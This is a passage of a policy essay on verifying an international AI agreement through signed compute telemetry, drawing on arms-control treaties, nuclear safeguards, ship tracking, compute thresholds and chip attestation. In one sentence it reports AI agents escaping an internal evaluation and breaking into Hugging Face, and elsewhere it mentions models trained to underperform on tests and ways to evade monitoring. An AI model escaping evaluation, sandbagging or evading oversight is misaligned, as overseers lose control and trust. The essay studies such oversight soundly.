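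New START allowed the United States and Russia to exchange telemetry on up to five missile launches each per year. In its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which ran the treaty, set the number at one per side in every year from 2012 to 2019. Each side therefore shared data on eight launches out of a possible 40. The launching side chose which launch to share, and the telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, let it hide the data from any other launch by any method. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, called the first single exchange a bad precedent, and the next seven decisions support that view because they kept the number at one.

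The data also arrived months after the launches. The commission's decision of 11 April 2019 covered launches in 2018, and each side then had 60 days to deliver, so a recording of a January 2018 launch could reach the other side 17 months later. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed to match a given AI model. At that rate, if AI developers reported on the same timetable, the computing needed would fall almost fivefold before the report arrived.

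The telemetry exchange ended because it depended on a yearly agreement that Russia could block by refusing to meet. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also cites unsatisfactory implementation of parts of the treaty. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the commission had to agree each year on a number of launches, Russia refused to meet, and the United States would not send recordings unilaterally. Without an agreed number, neither side owed the other any telemetry.

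The United States could still assess Russia's nuclear forces using satellites and other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above New START's limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

If AI telemetry stopped, outside observers would have much less other evidence to rely on than the parties to START I had. Each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile-missile shelters and leave the launchers on view for satellites. A photograph of a data centre with its roof open would show racks of servers but not what they were computing.

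### A network that runs without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. States have built most of its monitoring system anyway. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, a reposted release from the treaty's organisation in Vienna, reports that 307 of a planned 337 facilities have been certified.

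This is legally possible because the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to get the verification system ready, which includes operating the stations and data centre provisionally. All 187 signatories are members of the commission (CTBTO, 2025), so a government can take part for decades without ratifying.

The stations use four methods. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up air waves too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample radioactive gases. Radioactive traces matter because ground waves alone cannot show whether a large explosion was nuclear or chemical. The main seismic stations send data continuously, auxiliary ones send it on request from the data centre, and radionuclide stations report daily.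 Stations sign their data digitally, and even a well-forged record from one station would look inconsistent with records of the same event from neighbouring countries.

The blog post *The power of verification* (2025) reports that every signatory can read the results. The data centre analyses the signals but leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. This protects the technical staff from accusations of bias, and it means the organisation does not formally accuse any state of testing.

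The network has difficulty detecting very small explosions and tests in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site only if the treaty were in force. Stations also wear out, and the CTBTO (2026) says keeping them running over the long term was a central part of its work in 2025.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) presents the network as a model for AI. Australia hosts 21 of its facilities, the third-largest number of any country, although it has no nuclear weapons. It has no frontier AI models either, so the article argues it could help verify an AI agreement without favouring laboratories of its own or wanting a rival's secrets. The article concedes that China may not regard an American ally as neutral. It suggests testing power monitoring in some of Australia's 160 data centres.

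That is a sensible place to develop instruments, but AI monitors could not work at a distance as seismic stations do. A station in the Australian desert can record an explosion on another continent because the shock travels through the Earth, whereas a meter in Sydney cannot measure a computing cluster in Texas or Inner Mongolia. AI monitors would have to be installed at the sites themselves, with permission from the states that own the secrets, and neighbouring countries would have no recordings of their own to compare.

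### Nuclear safeguards and the Iraqi programme

A state with a standard safeguards agreement reports to the IAEA how much nuclear material each facility holds, and reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Inspectors then compare these accounts with what they find. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. Its accounts should show 510. If inspectors measure 507, three kilograms are unaccounted for. That may be measurement error or material stuck in pipes, and it is well below the eight kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

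The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between inspections. One type of seal has a loop of optical fibre that runs through a container's lid and an electronic unit that records when the seal is opened. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings photograph storage areas and digitally sign the images. Where the state agrees, some of these devices send their data straight to the IAEA, which reduces the need for inspections. The IAEA keeps the details confidential and publishes only general conclusions about each group of states.

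Iraq showed the limits of this system. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections, and inspectors had reported no diversion of its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large uranium enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had been visiting. The IAEA's seals and cameras had not detected the programme because they were installed only on equipment the agency knew about.

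The IAEA had always required states to declare all their nuclear material. After Iraq, its board made clear that inspectors should check whether these declarations were complete as well as correct. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors better means to do so. A state that accepts it must also describe activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and list every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

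In its yearly conclusions, the IAEA can say at most that a state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, unless the state has accepted the protocol, in which case the agency can say the same of all its nuclear material after a long evaluation. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol, and Iran had not done so when an exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002. Wasil and colleagues describe how IAEA inspectors later confirmed violations.

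AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium, some of which sticks to pipes. If 2,000 of 100,000 chips are scrapped, exactly 98,000 remain. But even a perfect chip count is weaker evidence that nothing has been misused. To use plutonium in a weapon, a state has to take it out of the plant, which leaves a gap in the accounts or breaks a seal. The owner of the hypothetical cluster could train a forbidden model without moving any chips. The authority needs telemetry because counting alone would not detect this.

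### Tracking ships

Tracking ships is more like tracking chips, since ships are numerous, legal to own and mostly owned by private companies. Under a 2006 amendment to the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage and mobile drilling units must send automatic reports when they travel internationally. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees this system, called Long-Range Identification and Tracking. Each report contains the ship's identity and position and the time. Terminals normally send a report every six hours, and the authorities can remotely increase the rate to one every 15 minutes.

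The flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, can read its position reports wherever it is. A port state can read them once the ship has announced that it is coming, and a coastal state can read them when the ship is within 1,000 nautical miles of its shore. The flag state may withhold the reports from coastal states for security reasons. National and regional data centres hold the reports, which the IMO does not collect. A central exchange passes requests and replies between the centres, and a separate body audits the system.

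The data centres authenticate one another, and each ship's terminal has to pass a test before it joins. The position is less secure because it comes from satellite navigation. Anyone who feeds the receiver a false signal can make an approved terminal send a false location. Signed telemetry from an operator's own sensors has the same weakness.

The scheme excludes warships, fishing boats and small vessels, and a captain may switch the terminal off if reporting would endanger the ship. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles between routine reports, and the reports don't show its cargo. Most ships eventually dock where port officials can inspect them, which can make up for some of these gaps. A computing cluster doesn't move, so its regulator may be the only official who ever visits it.

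The six-hour interval would suit computing better than shipping. In six hours, the hypothetical cluster would perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The weekly summary is frequent enough to track a declared 90-day run, but an undeclared run could cross the EU threshold in under three days and finish before the next summary was due.

### Design rules for an AI authority

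The authority should start counting AI chips at the factory. START I gave each mobile missile a unique identifier, and its inspectors watched certain missile plants around the clock. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspectors could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold a restricted item. AI chips can fit in a rucksack, so guards at the factory gate would achieve little. The authority would have to rely mainly on serial numbers and sales records, which is feasible because so few companies make the most advanced chips. START I also began with a full exchange of data on existing weapons. The authority would need a similar opening declaration, since a count that started with new chips would miss those that companies had already bought.

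Every telemetry reading should help check a limit in the agreement. START I relied on telemetry because throw-weight was difficult to monitor without it. No limit in New START depended on telemetry, so sharing it became a courtesy. If the AI agreement limits training computation, developers should report chip activity and running time. They will resent having to report readings that don't help check a stated limit, and their governments will find such requirements easy to bargain away.

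The reporting duty should continue until the parties agree to change it. Under New START, the telemetry exchange continued only if the parties agreed, so one government could stop it by refusing to meet. A continuing duty will not keep a great power in the agreement, but it would force one that wanted to stop reporting to break an explicit obligation. The authority should also choose which stored logs to examine. New START let the side that launched a missile choose which launches to share data from. A developer with the same choice could share its least revealing week of logs each year and encrypt the rest.

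A developer's signed record needs to be checked against a source that the developer does not control. Under START I, that source was openly broadcast missile telemetry, and the test-ban network uses stations in neighbouring countries. For a data centre, the most likely equivalent is an independent power meter, whose readings the authority can compare with the chip activity in the developer's record. The meter would not identify the model in training, but it would make it harder for a developer to keep 20,000 busy chips out of both records.

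The two sides should agree on the measuring equipment before anyone relies on it. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) covers demonstrations of playback equipment, and a later agreement in the same set of documents covers inspectors' tamper-detection equipment. The tamper-detection equipment had to be commercially available to both countries, and the host could examine it. Similar rules would suit power meters and the software that reads chip counters. Chip makers could also demonstrate each new generation's counters to the authority before the first large delivery, as both treaties required for new recording media.

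Short reports should arrive often and detailed ones less often. A daily message giving a site's identity and number of active chips would reveal little about a developer's methods. If a cluster stopped reporting, the authority would still know within a day and could then ask for the fuller log.

Work on monitoring instruments can begin before the political questions are settled. States already fund the test-ban monitoring network and share its data, even though the treaty is not in force. AI monitoring would be more intrusive, because the equipment would sit inside their most valuable facilities. A preparatory body could start with volunteers in countries such as Australia and at least find out whether the technology works at full scale.

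The authority should also expect to learn of the most serious violations from sources outside its own monitoring system. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work, and Iraq's nuclear work was discovered after a war. The founding agreement should therefore let staff act on tips, satellite images and purchase records, and should protect people who give them information. An authority restricted to signed telemetry would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha, where inspectors checked the buildings Iraq had declared but not the neighbouring ones.

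## Deciding who must report

A treaty could base a data centre owner's duty to send signed summaries on the computation used to train a model, the size of a chip cluster, the model's measured abilities, the developer's revenue or spending, or the use of a model inside the company before release. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's views, explains why. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the code. Training computation also rises with cost, so a threshold based on it singles out the companies that can best afford the paperwork.

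### Counting the computation

Total training computation is the number of chips (N), times each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (H), times the share of that peak the chips achieve (U), times the running time in seconds (L):

C = N × H × U × L

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act. The share U, called utilisation, stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other's results. The hypothetical cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation. The formula gives the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second assumed earlier, and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days.

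Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs for an outsider to know. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%, which would put the 90-day run anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above 10²⁶, but a shorter run might not be. Training for 25 days comes to 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, just under a 10²⁶ threshold, and 1.1 × 10²⁶ at 50%, just over it. A developer could therefore avoid the rules for such a run by slightly understating its utilisation.

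The operation count also depends on the number format. Chips typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. So does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. If the developer switched to 8-bit numbers and kept utilisation at 40%, the same 90 days would count as 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

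Another method estimates training computation from the model instead of the hardware. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate corrections to the parameters. Total computation is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 52 trillion tokens, would need about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the hardware figure.

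Real estimates rarely match so well. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator average them. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex uses the harmonic mean, but with a gap of that size the choice changes the result by only about 1%. The hardware method suits an authority that receives telemetry better, because the chips can supply some of the inputs and the developer doesn't have to reveal the size of its model.

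### What goes into the count

A rule also has to specify which computation counts toward a model's total. The Commission generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private texts with another model and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Evaluations, failed experiments and calculations repeated to save memory do not count. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to generate text that other models could reuse, even if the text is private.

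Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on generating private text for it. The Commission's rule counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, while the rule in the study counts only the 9 × 10²⁵ spent on training. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would have to report under the Commission's rule but not under the study's.

The choice of which computation to count matters more for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising and receiving scores. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depend on the state of the model in training. An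 authority would still have to recognise practice in the telemetry, where it could easily be mistaken for inference.

The published rules also allow some error. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. On the 90-day run, these allowances come to 9.3 × 10²⁵, 6.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively, so even the smallest exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

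That does little harm when a form only has to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. But an authority that compares readings with a declaration could miss a second large model whose compute falls within the margin of error. It would do better to set the allowance in FLOP. An allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP would mean measuring the 90-day run to within about 3%. Telemetry experiments so far have classified types of work rather than totalled FLOP, so it is unclear whether chip counters can be that accurate.

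### Where to draw the line

The thresholds in current laws and proposals vary by a factor of 10,000. The table shows how long the hypothetical cluster would take to reach each one, and how long an invented small developer with 1,000 of the same chips would take.

| Training FLOP | Where the line appears | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
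| 10²³ | EU: basic duties for general-purpose models | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU: extra duties for "systemic risk" | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ | Revoked US order; California's SB 53 | 29 days | 8 years |

The compute thresholds in the MIRI draft are low because its purpose is to stop progress. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already exceeds the upper threshold. With thresholds that low, the small developer would need permission for any run longer than seven hours. An authority that only collects records has no reason to burden the developer that much.

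Erben and colleagues think even the EU line is too low and recommend 10²⁶, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would pass 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, far too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing. They also cite an estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. A company with that budget can afford to send a notice, but the meters and inspections of a full telemetry duty could be a serious expense. An international duty could therefore require a one-off notice at 10²⁵ and telemetry at 10²⁶. Neither number has a clear scientific basis, an objection that the researcher Sara Hooker has raised and Erben and colleagues largely concede.

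### Why the line becomes less reliable

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold by reducing the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At the threefold yearly reduction cited in the MIRI draft, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the telemetry threshold.

Whether to lower or raise the reporting threshold depends on what it is for. Catching every model with a given dangerous ability requires lowering it, which would also bring in many older and less capable models. If the aim is to catch only the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise, because the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

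Erben and colleagues favour a reporting threshold that moves with the leading models. One option they discuss would set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the 90-day run held the record, the threshold would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would find it hard to plan around a moving threshold, and a leading laboratory could time its announcements to shift it. A rising threshold would also release models from the duty just as their abilities became cheap enough for many more people to reproduce. Erben and colleagues would handle those models through other rules, which is reasonable for the EU, where such rules exist, but a new international authority would have none.

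Post-training, the training done after the main run, can add abilities with very little computation. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more computation. Gains on one test don't show that small models can match large ones generally. But developers have also begun to use more computation for post-training, which accounted for about 20% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

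The EU counts post-training by the original developer towards the model's total, but is more lenient when another company does it. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical cluster published its finished model, trained with 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another company could add 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and stay just below one-third. The rule protects small companies that adapt large models, but an international duty should also require telemetry for any modification above 10²⁶ FLOP, however much computation the original model used.

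Computation at the time of use is harder to bring within a training threshold. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or drafts many answers and picks the best. A company could therefore train a model below the threshold and make up some of the difference by running it on more chips. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out because it happens after the developer's work is done. If it were added to the training total, a modest but popular model would eventually cross any threshold just by serving customers.

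A developer can also split its work among cloud companies. If it rented 20,000 chips from each of five companies for 90 days, each company would see 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the developer would know that the total was 3.1 × 10²⁶. The threshold should therefore apply to the total compute used for the model, wherever the chips are. The rules could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The revoked American order included a plan to do this for foreign customers. But around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not enforce such a rule alone, and a developer could still rent through several shell companies.

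Developers could also split the model itself. For example, they could train ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combine them into one larger model. The Commission's guidelines would count the total, 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest part, because combined models rarely gain in proportion to the computation used to train them, but they admit that this could let developers hide computation. The authority should use the total, which overstates some models' abilities but removes the incentive to split them.

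### Other triggers

A threshold based on cluster size avoids most of these counting problems. The revoked American order required reports on clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The hypothetical cluster has a peak of exactly 10²⁰, so one more chip would have made it reportable. A cluster threshold covers reinforcement learning, heavy use of a finished model and secret internal projects. The authority can check compliance against chip sales and electricity supply. The threshold also suits small developers that rent their chips, because the cluster's owner has to report.

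It would miss developers that do a lot with few chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, about a fiftieth of the number in the hypothetical cluster. It would also cover some large computers that do no AI work, such as those used for weather forecasting, whose owners would at least have to register and explain what the machines do.

Measured capability is closer than training computation to what governments worry about, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Scores depend on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can deliberately train a model to do badly. Small developers would also have to pay for tests to prove that the duty did not apply to them. Capability therefore works better as a backstop to a computation threshold. The Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific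 panel. Test scores can also give reason to question a declaration if they are much higher than the reported computation would suggest.

Revenue is easy to look up, and a high revenue threshold exempts universities and start-ups. It also exempts state laboratories and companies that have raised billions from investors but have little to sell, although either could own a cluster of 100,000 chips. Spending better reflects a project's size, but accountants would have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count. A fixed spending limit would also allow larger runs each year, because computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper annually, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues. The authority could use revenue to set each developer's fees, but not to decide who reports.

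Internal use is a weak point in the EU's rules, which apply once a company places a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that used a model only to speed up its own research might have no duties. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation. A telemetry duty that began with training would apply whether or not the developer meant to release the model. Research institutes that never sell anything would also have to report, but only if their training runs were large enough.

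The most workable rule would probably require owners of large clusters to register them, and developers to give notice of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and send telemetry for runs above 10²⁶. The authority could also designate a model below both thresholds. A small developer with 1,000 chips would normally have no duties.

### What developers already have to report

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. The notice gives the estimated total to two significant figures and explains the method. Because companies reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to make this estimate before the main run starts. Erben and colleagues give different figures in different passages for when a developer can be reasonably sure it will pass the threshold, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training.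 They recommend that the notice also state the inputs to the compute formula, which are the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the duration of the run.

Developers above the line must also report serious incidents and keep records of the computing resources, training time and energy they used, which the Commission's AI Office can request. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The act, which the EU amended in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

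On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers and order corrections, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It began in late August by sending requests for information to companies, some of them Chinese, and by October it was reviewing more than 30 replies on safety and security, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026).

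California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their safety frameworks and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the purpose is to gather evidence for later policy. As California implements the law, it still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover.

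California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Existing report | When it is due | Possible use by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Once, within two weeks | Declared plan to compare with telemetry |
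| EU records of computation, time and energy | On request | Check on the final total |
| California's summaries of internal-use risk | Normally every three months | Sign of an important unreleased model |
| Incident reports in the EU, California and New York | After an incident | Reason to examine stored logs |
| New York registration | From November 2026 | Starting list of covered developers |

An international duty could reuse all of these reports if national law let regulators pass them on, which would save developers some duplicate paperwork. The EU notice would be the most useful because it gives the authority a figure to test. But the developer writes every report in the table, and none requires the chips or the data centre to sign a record during training. The 20,000 stray chips in the fifth week of the hypothetical run could have done 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even if they had been training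 a separate model, it would not have reached the notice threshold in the EU, California or New York.

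## Specifying and signing the telemetry

The authority's staff would do better to start with the developer's claims than with a list of everything an AI chip can measure, because those claims determine which readings the authority needs.

The developer of the hypothetical cluster has told its regulator that 100,000 chips at one site will train one model for 90 days. That plan includes claims about which chips are running, where they are, how long they run and what work they do. If the rules also require a safety test during the run and limits on the model's network access, the developer is making two more claims, about procedure. The table pairs each claim with evidence that could support it.

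| Claim | Signal | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| These are the registered chips | A signature from the key inside each chip, matched to a registry | Someone may have extracted a key; unregistered chips don't appear at all |
| The chips are at the named site | Reply times to several servers at known places | The method gives a region, not a building |
| The chips ran for 2.4 million chip-hours today | Activity counters, compared with metered electricity | The operator's software may alter the readings before anything signs them |
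| The chips were training a model, or running one | The pattern of processor, memory, power and data-transfer readings | An operator may disguise the work, and some kinds of training look like inference |
| This particular model ran | A fingerprint of the model's weights | The fingerprint identifies a file but gives no information about its abilities |
| The developer ran the required test | Signed fingerprints of the test program, the model and the result | The test may be poor, or the developer may have trained the model to do badly on it |
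| The containment settings were active | A fingerprint of the settings, and whether the software was blocking forbidden actions or only logging them | The settings may have a gap that nobody noticed |

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. A signature made with a chip's registered key establishes the chip's identity unless somebody has stolen the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen timing servers, which could roughly check a chip's location, would cost less than $1 million over several years. Classifiers can only estimate the type of work a chip is doing. Ansari reports that they recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative data centres, but as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

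The fingerprint in the last three rows is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the whole string, so two matching hashes are excellent evidence that two files are identical. But the hashes of a model and a slightly retrained copy look unrelated. Training changes the weights at every step, so a developer would have to hash the copies it saves at intervals.

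Hashes would have helped the authority check the developer's explanation that the 20,000 stray chips were testing an interim version. If the hash of the model on those chips had matched the hash of a copy saved from the main run on day 28, the authority could have largely accepted the explanation. The activity pattern alone is much weaker evidence. IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a working draft, proposes a common format for claims about a model's weights, the origin of its training data and the limits on its access to data.

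### Attestation step by step

RFC 9334, the document in which Birkholz and colleagues define the attester, verifier and relying party, lists telemetry among the things that Evidence may contain. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it for information and not as a standard, so it describes roles and leaves the message formats to others. On the hypothetical cluster, each chip would be an attester, the national regulator would run the verifier, and the authority would be the relying party. Attestation would then work as follows:

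1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip, or the chip generates a key that never leaves it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. Birkholz and colleagues call such a certificate an Endorsement.
2. When the chip starts up, a small program in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the software that reads the activity counters. No program can change the measurement of itself.
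3. The verifier sends the chip an unpredictable number, called a nonce.
4. The chip combines the nonce, the start-up hashes and its readings, and signs them together as Evidence.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the start-up hashes with Reference Values, which are normally the hashes of software versions the maker has approved.
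6. The verifier signs its verdict and passes it to the authority, which decides what to do.

Nothing in this sequence measures the read-only program or the key itself, so the verifier has to trust the maker for both. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the process that puts keys into chips can forge Evidence. Relying on chip makers would be awkward in a treaty, because China would be trusting certificates from NVIDIA and the United States would be trusting certificates from Chinese makers. The maker also supplies the approved hashes, although the authority's laboratory could itself test the versions they identify.

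The nonce prevents the operator from resending an old signed record. If the verifier challenged every chip each hour, it would have to track 2.4 million nonces a day. Birkholz and colleagues describe a lighter method in which a central service sends everyone the same number, called an epoch ID, and replaces it at intervals. Signed timestamps are simpler still, but they need a clock that the operator can't change, which many protected computing environments lack.

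A fresh nonce shows when the chip signed its readings, but not when it took them. This hardly matters for firmware, which seldom changes, but a chip could sign yesterday's telemetry with today's nonce. One remedy is for each chip to report a running total of its FLOP that can only increase. A chip in the cluster performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so its total should rise by roughly that amount between daily records. If the operator replayed yesterday's total, the chip would appear to have done no work, even though the electricity meter would show that it had drawn power.

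Whether the signature can be trusted also depends on how the readings get from the counter to the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, which stores and signs values it receives from another component and takes no measurements itself. The protected code that signs the activity readings should therefore take them directly from the hardware, not from the operator's software.

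Checking telemetry takes more judgement than checking firmware. A verifier can compare a firmware hash with an approved list, but a day's activity has no approved value, so the verifier can instead check whether the reported figures are within possible ranges and consistent with each other. No chip can run for more than 24 hours a day, and the chip in this example can't perform more than 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, which is its peak speed times the length of the day. If a chip reports heavy training but draws only as much power as an idle chip, either it is faulty or its owner is being dishonest.

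### Who gives the verdict

RFC 9334 describes two ways for the verdict to reach the authority. In the passport model, the data centre sends its Evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and presents it to the authority. In the background-check model, the data centre sends its Evidence to the authority, which forwards it to the verifier for a verdict. The passport model protects secrets better because the authority sees only the verdict, but it requires the authority to trust the regulator's verifier.

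The authority could use the passport model on most days and reappraise the original Evidence on a few days it chooses. That Evidence would still carry the chips' signatures, so the regulator could not have altered it. The developer needs protection too. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attester can require the verifier to attest first, so the data centre could refuse to send anything until the regulator's server had shown that it was running the agreed program.

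In this model, the relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until it receives a good verdict. This suits a bank deciding whether to connect to a computer, but under a treaty, a one-hour failure of the regulator's server would put all 100,000 chips in breach. The authority needs a third status, "not yet known", with a deadline for resolving it.

Engineers have much more experience of attesting a machine when it starts than of re-attesting it while it runs. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, calls launch-time attestation foundational but finds that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". The review draft, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), covers how often to attest, how to stop replays and how to maintain continuity after a reboot. A telemetry duty would need agreed rules on all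 three, and reboots are a particular problem for running totals that must never reset to zero.

### A sample daily record

An undeclared run could finish between two weekly summaries, so the site should also send a short daily record. The example below, with invented entries, is for day 31, in the week when 20,000 chips left the main run.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Registered site 17 | Authority's registry |
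| Record number | 31, with the hash of record 30 | Site's signing server |
| Period | Day 31, midnight to midnight, with 24 hourly epoch IDs | Site's clock and the verifier |
| Chips | 100,000 registered; all answered at least once | Chip signatures |
| Firmware | All chips on approved versions | Start-up hashes |
| Running time | 2,399,000 of 2,400,000 chip-hours | Activity counters |
| Type of work | Training-like: 1,920,000 chip-hours; inference-like: 479,000 | Classifier at the site |
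| Training computation | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today; 1.05 × 10²⁶ since day 1 | Calculated from the counters |
| Electricity | 3,000 megawatt-hours | Independent meter |
| Model | Hash of the copy saved on day 28 | Developer's statement |
| Tests | None due today | Approved plan |
| Containment | Hash of the network rules; mode: blocking | Developer's statement |
| Gaps | 500 chips silent from 13:00 to 15:00; network fault | Developer's statement |
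| Log fingerprint | One hash covering 24 hourly logs | Site's signing server |
| Signatures | Site and regulator's verifier | Their signing keys |

The right-hand column matters because a single signature at the bottom can make every entry look equally reliable. If the hardware can't yet attest to an entry, the record should label it as the developer's statement. The regulator can then rely on the chip count without giving the same weight to the containment entry.

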